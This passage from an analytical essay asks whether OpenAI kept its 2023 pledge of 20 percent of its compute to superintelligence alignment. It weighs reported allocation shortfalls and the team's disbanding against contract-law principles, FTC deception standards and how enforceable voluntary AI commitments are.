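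OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing its records. If its quarters follow the calendar, it would have drawn up only three regular budgets between the announcement and the team's end, for the last quarter of 2023 and the first two of 2024. Those budgets would show whether 1 to 2 percent is right and whether the team's allocation fell after November 2023. The flex requests would show how much more compute the team asked for and how often OpenAI agreed. In its July 2024 letter to the senators, OpenAI offered none of these records and did not deny that the team had received less than 20 percent.

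## Did refusing the team's requests break the pledge?

Refusing the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute did not by itself break the pledge, because OpenAI had not promised compute on demand. If OpenAI promised the compute to the team itself, it broke that promise when it disbanded the team. The pledge's wording suggests the compute was for work on superintelligence alignment by any team. In that case, OpenAI probably fell behind in the first year under the most demanding schedule, but it has until July 2027 to deliver under the least demanding one.

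### Three separate acts

Kahn reported that OpenAI refused the team's flex requests, gave it a small regular allocation, and finally disbanded it. Each would break a different kind of promise.

#### Refusing a flex request

Suppose a bank agrees to lend a firm up to £20 million whenever the firm asks. The bank breaks its promise the first time it turns down a request within that limit. If it instead agrees to lend a total of £20 million by 2027, it can turn down a request in 2024 and still keep its word, as long as it doesn't miss the total or make it impossible to reach.

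OpenAI's wording is closer to the second promise, because it wrote that it was "dedicating" compute and did not mention requests. A single refusal also makes little difference to a total. Refusing 5 units for six weeks would have withheld about 0.6 unit-years, or 3 percent of the smaller total of 20 unit-years.

The refusals matter more as evidence. The team's repeated requests suggest that it had a use for more chips, which weakens one defence OpenAI could have made of a low allocation, that a new team didn't need more. Granting the requests would also have been an easy way to move towards 20 percent.

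#### Setting a low regular allocation

The low allocation is more serious, because a standing share of compute would have been part of the team's regular budget. If OpenAI owed the team a fifth of the baseline throughout the four years, it broke the pledge every quarter it provided much less. A slow start would have been fair while new chips arrived, but Kahn's sources said the team never came close to its share.

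If OpenAI owed only a total, the low allocation mattered much less, because OpenAI could have made up the shortfall later. A team with 1.5 units would have used about 1.3 unit-years by 17 May 2024. To reach 20 unit-years by July 2027, OpenAI would then have needed to supply an average of 6 units, about 3 percent of the compute it had in mid-2024. Even 80 unit-years would have required an average of only 25 units, or about 13 percent.

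#### Disbanding the team

If the pledge was for the team alone, OpenAI could not deliver the rest of the promised compute on any schedule once it had disbanded the team, unless it later rebuilt it. OpenAI is not known to have done so.

If OpenAI pledged the compute to work on superintelligence alignment, rather than to the Superalignment team, then disbanding the team did not by itself break the pledge. OpenAI could have moved the researchers and their chips to other groups and continued the work there. It did reassign the researchers, but it has not disclosed how much compute they had for this work afterwards.

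### The verdict on each reading

The table gives a verdict for each combination of schedule and recipient. "Unknown" means OpenAI should have delivered some compute by that date, but the public evidence does not show whether it did.

| What OpenAI owed | Date | The team only | Superintelligence alignment, by any team | All safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the baseline throughout | May 2024 | Broken by the low allocation | Unknown, probably broken | Unknown |
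| | December 2026 | Broken | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5 percent throughout | May 2024 | Broken by the disbanding, perhaps earlier | Unknown | Unknown |
| | December 2026 | Broken | Unknown | Unknown |
| 1 or 2 percent for three years, then the bulk | May 2024 | Broken by the disbanding | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| | December 2026 | Broken | Unknown | Unknown |
| A total by July 2027, with no earlier dates | May 2024 | Broken by the disbanding | Not yet due | Not yet due |
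| | December 2026 | Broken | Not yet due | Not yet due |

The conclusion that the low allocation broke the pledge relies on anonymous sources, whereas OpenAI itself confirmed that it had disbanded the team. On the back-loaded schedule, the team's reported compute roughly covered the small amount due by May 2024. The large deliveries on that schedule should have started by December 2026, since the fourth year had begun by then.

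The first row includes "probably" because it is an inference. The team had the equivalent of 1 to 4 units, so other groups would have needed at least 16 more units for OpenAI to reach 20. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem. Leike also said in August 2023 that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, which left other groups with little to scale up.

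#### Why the denominator matters

If the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent is a share of OpenAI's current compute, it represents more chips every year as capacity grows. One percent of current compute equals 5 percent of the baseline once capacity reaches five times the baseline, and 2 percent does once capacity reaches 2.5 times the baseline.

By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's capacity was only about twice the baseline when OpenAI disbanded the team. The team would then have had 2 to 4 percent of the baseline, slightly too little even for the 5 percent schedule. But the baseline could have been half the estimate, in which case capacity had grown fourfold and the team had 4 to 8 percent. The table therefore leaves open whether the low allocation alone broke a promise of 5 percent.

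By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 17 times the estimated baseline compute. One to 2 percent of that would be 17 to 34 percent of the baseline, so OpenAI could have matched the most demanding schedule by then while using such a small share of its compute on superintelligence alignment. This would not make up for the early years, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 2024 shortfall continued.

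#### All safety work

If the pledge covered all safety work, nobody has shown whether OpenAI kept it. Kahn's sources knew about one team's budget, and other groups may have used far more compute. OpenAI told the senators that it continued to uphold the commitment but gave no figures.

Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November 2026 also leaves the question open. In it, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, at "a real competitive cost". The pause may have freed chips for that work, but OpenAI did not say how many the work used, and idle chips would not count as compute dedicated to safety.

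### How to read an ambiguous promise

Courts and regulators have developed standards for deciding what an unclear promise commits someone to. These standards apply here only by analogy. OpenAI announced the pledge publicly and asked for nothing in return, so it lacked the exchange that normally makes a promise a contract. The pledge also concerned research rather than a product OpenAI was selling. The standards are still useful because lawyers developed them for other disputes, which makes it harder to choose a rule just because it favours one side.

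#### Plain meaning

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of US contract law that courts often follow, although it is not law. Under the sections that Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces, a court gives words their "generally prevailing meaning" unless the parties intended a different one. It reads the document as a whole, gives specific terms more weight than general ones, and tries to give every term some effect. It also gives great weight to the parties' main purpose, if it can identify one.

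These rules favour the longer version of the pledge, because "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" is more specific than "this effort". They also count against holding back all the compute until the last month, because "dedicate" usually means to set something aside for a purpose.

The pledge's plain meaning does not include a schedule, though. When a contract lacks an essential term, a court can supply a reasonable one. If a seller agrees to deliver goods but gives no date, the court will require delivery within a reasonable time. A judge might require OpenAI to provide the compute at a reasonable pace. But OpenAI gave an end date, so the judge might decide that nothing essential was missing.

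The Restatement also weakens OpenAI's later claim that the commitment was "always intended" for safety work across the company. It counts the intention a party has shown, even if the party privately had a different one. The commentary adds that a party's "self-serving conduct" deserves no weight, so OpenAI could not cite the team's low allocation as proof that it had promised only a little compute early on.

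It is harder to say whether a court would consider Leike's interviews. The Restatement allows a court to consider all the circumstances, which could include how Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, explained it at the time. But courts in most US states stick more closely to the written text and might ignore the interviews if they thought the announcement was clear enough.

#### Construction against the drafter

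When a promise has several reasonable meanings, courts sometimes choose the one that is worse for whoever wrote it. Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, "that meaning is generally preferred which operates against the party who supplies the words".

A North Carolina appeals court explained why courts read unclear wording against its drafter in Joyner v. Adams, a 1987 case that Open Casebook reproduces. The drafter is more likely to have protected its own interests and to know where the wording is uncertain, and may even have left it vague on purpose. Courts therefore mostly use the rule when one side had more bargaining power. In Joyner, a landlord and a developer disagreed about when a clause in their lease would raise the rent. The trial judge ruled against the developer as the drafter, but the appeals court found this was a mistake because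 both sides were experienced and had negotiated the clause closely.

The reasons behind the rule fit OpenAI's pledge well. OpenAI published the wording, and neither the public nor the researchers it hoped to hire could negotiate it. OpenAI also knew how much compute it had and how it planned to use it. Applied strictly, the rule would favour reading the pledge as 20 percent of the baseline throughout the four years, for superintelligence alignment rather than all safety work. On that reading, OpenAI would probably have broken the pledge by May 2024.

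But the rule can only be used to choose between reasonable meanings. Reading the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's future compute isn't reasonable, because it ignores "to date". Reading it as compute for one team alone probably isn't either, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute.

The rule is also awkward for the people with the strongest complaint. OpenAI credited the announcement to Leike and Sutskever, who led the team that had the most to gain from the pledge. If they accused the company of exploiting vague wording, it could reply that they had chosen the words themselves. It could not say that to a researcher who joined because of the pledge, or to a member of the public.

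It is also unclear how much the rule matters in practice. The legal scholars Leib and Thel (2016) describe it as a first principle of insurance law, but write that its relevance to contracts in general is "presumed rather than carefully examined". The rule is therefore a fair reason to doubt the reading of the pledge most convenient for OpenAI, but a weak basis for deciding how many chips the company owed.

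#### Repudiation before the due date

A party can breach a contract before its performance is due by making clear that it will not perform, which lawyers call anticipatory repudiation. ALB Law Firm's *Rules Governing Anticipatory Repudiation of Contracts* explains that in New York, a party normally does not breach a contract until the time for performance has run out. The exception is when the party says it will commit a serious breach, or voluntarily does something that leaves it unable, or apparently unable, to perform.

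Refusing a flex request is neither of these. An executive who turns down one experiment this quarter has not announced that the company will never deliver the total. *Repudiation of Contract*, an older law review article, similarly argues that repudiation requires "an affirmative disavowal of the contract". The low allocation does not meet this test either, because OpenAI could still have caught up.

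Disbanding the team is different from refusing its requests. If OpenAI had promised the compute to that team, it chose to do something that apparently left it unable to keep the promise. It could still keep the promise through other groups if the compute was meant for work on superalignment, whoever did it.

US law on sales of goods also lets people demand an assurance if they have good reason to fear that they won't get what they were promised. The official comments that the D.C. Council publishes treat a failure to provide an adequate assurance within 30 days as a repudiation. The nearest equivalent here is the letter in which the five senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz dated 22 July 2024. OpenAI replied nine days later that it would.

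OpenAI replied to the senators promptly and did not disavow the pledge, but it is debatable whether the reply was adequate. It gave no amounts or dates, and it described a wider group of recipients than OpenAI had in 2023. The wider description is a good reason to worry that OpenAI won't deliver what it originally promised, but it is not yet a refusal to do so.

#### What would mislead a reasonable audience

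The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out a test that depends more on the audience than on the author. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision about a product.

This test can be stricter on the seller than the rules for contracts. If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Accurate details further down the page may not make up for a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Someone who read only the introduction to OpenAI's announcement would have read about a new team and "this effort", but not about the other teams that might share the compute.

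The FTC does not hold companies responsible for every foolish misunderstanding, and gives the example of a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The common misunderstandings of the pledge were more reasonable than that. The Center for AI Safety, which follows the field closely, told its readers that the team had 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. Even some well-informed readers in 2023 thought that the pledge included compute OpenAI would acquire later. Leike himself used the short form in a tweet that AIwire quoted, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

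When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. OpenAI's announcement began and ended by inviting machine learning researchers to apply for jobs. Those researchers would have understood "to date" better than the general public, but they could reasonably have expected plenty of compute soon after they arrived.

The pledge seems to have mattered to people who joined the team. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi summarised a long interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team. According to this summary, the pledge was "a key part of recruiting many people" and OpenAI broke it. Aschenbrenner spoke under his own name, unlike Kahn's sources, and would have known how the team recruited. But he might have held a grudge, since OpenAI had reportedly fired him.

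However, the FTC's test concerns decisions about products and services, and a job applicant is not a customer. A few people may have paid for ChatGPT because they thought OpenAI was investing heavily in safety, but there is no evidence of how many. It would also matter whether the claim was misleading in July 2023, since OpenAI could have made the promise sincerely and changed its mind later. The report that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent is better evidence on this point than the refusals, because it suggests that the company may have had no definite plan to provide the compute.

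### Whether anyone could enforce the pledge

Some lawyers think AI companies' public promises are more binding than they look. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a law firm's article published less than three weeks after OpenAI's pledge, argued that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that leading AI companies had just made to the White House.

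The compute pledge is not much like the White House commitments, though the same argument could in principle apply to it. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, protect their models, and earn the public's trust. These duties mostly concern things that customers use, and none requires a company to spend a certain amount of compute on research.

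The FTC's recent AI cases also concern products. In comments to the agency, Sayyed (2026) lists cases against companies including DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies over claims about how well their AI worked. He stresses that such cases involve an "express, falsifiable claim". OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was express, but its vagueness protects the company, because outsiders can hardly prove it false without knowing the baseline or the schedule.

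A proposed FTC policy may not change this. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes a draft statement in which the FTC confirmed that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deception. The draft applies the usual deception test to companies that manipulate their AI systems to behave in ways consumers wouldn't reasonably expect. It was still open to comment when Reed Smith wrote, and a research budget would have little to do with its subject.

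*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more pessimistic about voluntary promises. It compares several ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act. It credits AI companies with investing more in safety than any law required, but rates their voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six measures, partly because companies revise them unilaterally. OpenAI's account to the senators shows how easy this can be, since the company needed nobody's permission to describe the recipient of the compute more broadly.

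The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also argues that companies tend to put model releases ahead of commitments that conflict with them. The Midas Project is a watchdog that campaigns for stricter accountability, and its evidence comes from tracking the companies' safety policies, not their compute budgets. But the compute pledge created the same kind of conflict between safety work and products.

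OpenAI has also made promises that are much easier to enforce. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed the company to restructure. OpenAI made these concessions to public officials, in formal documents, in exchange for their approval. Nobody could enforce the compute pledge in that way, and even the senators could only write a letter and publish the answer.

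### The letter and the spirit

Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team had violated the spirit of the pledge, even if its wording allowed the company to wait until 2027 to provide the compute.

Critics can appeal to the spirit of a promise to add terms they wish it had included, such as a fifth of all OpenAI's future compute.

But Stein-Perlman's version stays close to what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI offered the compute "to solve this problem within four years", and Leike explained that the amount was meant to show the company was serious. A team that repeatedly fails to get chips, and doesn't know when more will come, has little chance of solving the problem on time. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI's treatment of the team worked against both purposes.

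The letter and spirit of the pledge are also harder to separate than Stein-Perlman suggests. The commentary on the Restatement allows a court to adjust even explicit language to fit a purpose the parties shared. OpenAI's purpose is therefore evidence of what its words meant, and it makes it less plausible that the pledge, even read literally, required no compute until 2027.

His criticism is weaker for the period after May 2024. If OpenAI gave other teams plenty of compute for superintelligence alignment, it may have returned to the spirit of the pledge without the original team, but too little is public to tell whether it did.

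### OpenAI's best defence

OpenAI could first argue that nobody could expect it to follow the 2023 plan exactly, because it warned in the announcement that "our research priorities will evolve substantially as we learn more about the problem". It would make little sense to run chips on a method that no longer looked promising just to reach 20 percent.

A case in the Restatement's commentary supports this sort of flexibility. A divorced father agrees to make yearly payments for his son's maintenance and education. The son finishes school and joins the army. The father doesn't have to pay while his son serves, because the payments would not serve their main purpose. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could hold back compute that nobody could use for superintelligence alignment.

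But the team was asking for more compute, and according to Kahn's source, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI's warning was also about priorities within the research, such as which methods to study, and does not cover a decision to put other work ahead of the problem. In Zvi's summary, Aschenbrenner described "reprioritization" after November 2023 and a company that had decided to go in a different direction. That sounds more like a change in how much the problem mattered to OpenAI than a discovery about how to solve it.

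OpenAI could also argue that other teams may do the work. This fully answers the claim that it had to give the compute to the Superalignment team, but it shows only that OpenAI could have kept its promise in another way. To show that it did, OpenAI would have to name the projects and state how much compute they used.

OpenAI's strongest argument is that the four years have not ended. If the pledge was for a total amount of compute by 5 July 2027, OpenAI can still meet it, and its growth has made this much easier. Even if it had provided nothing before December 2026, supplying 20 unit-years by the deadline would take about 2 percent of the compute it had at the end of 2025, and supplying 80 would take about 8 percent.

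But this argument holds only if OpenAI owed a total over the period rather than a share throughout it. Researchers would also have little time to use compute that arrived in the last seven months.
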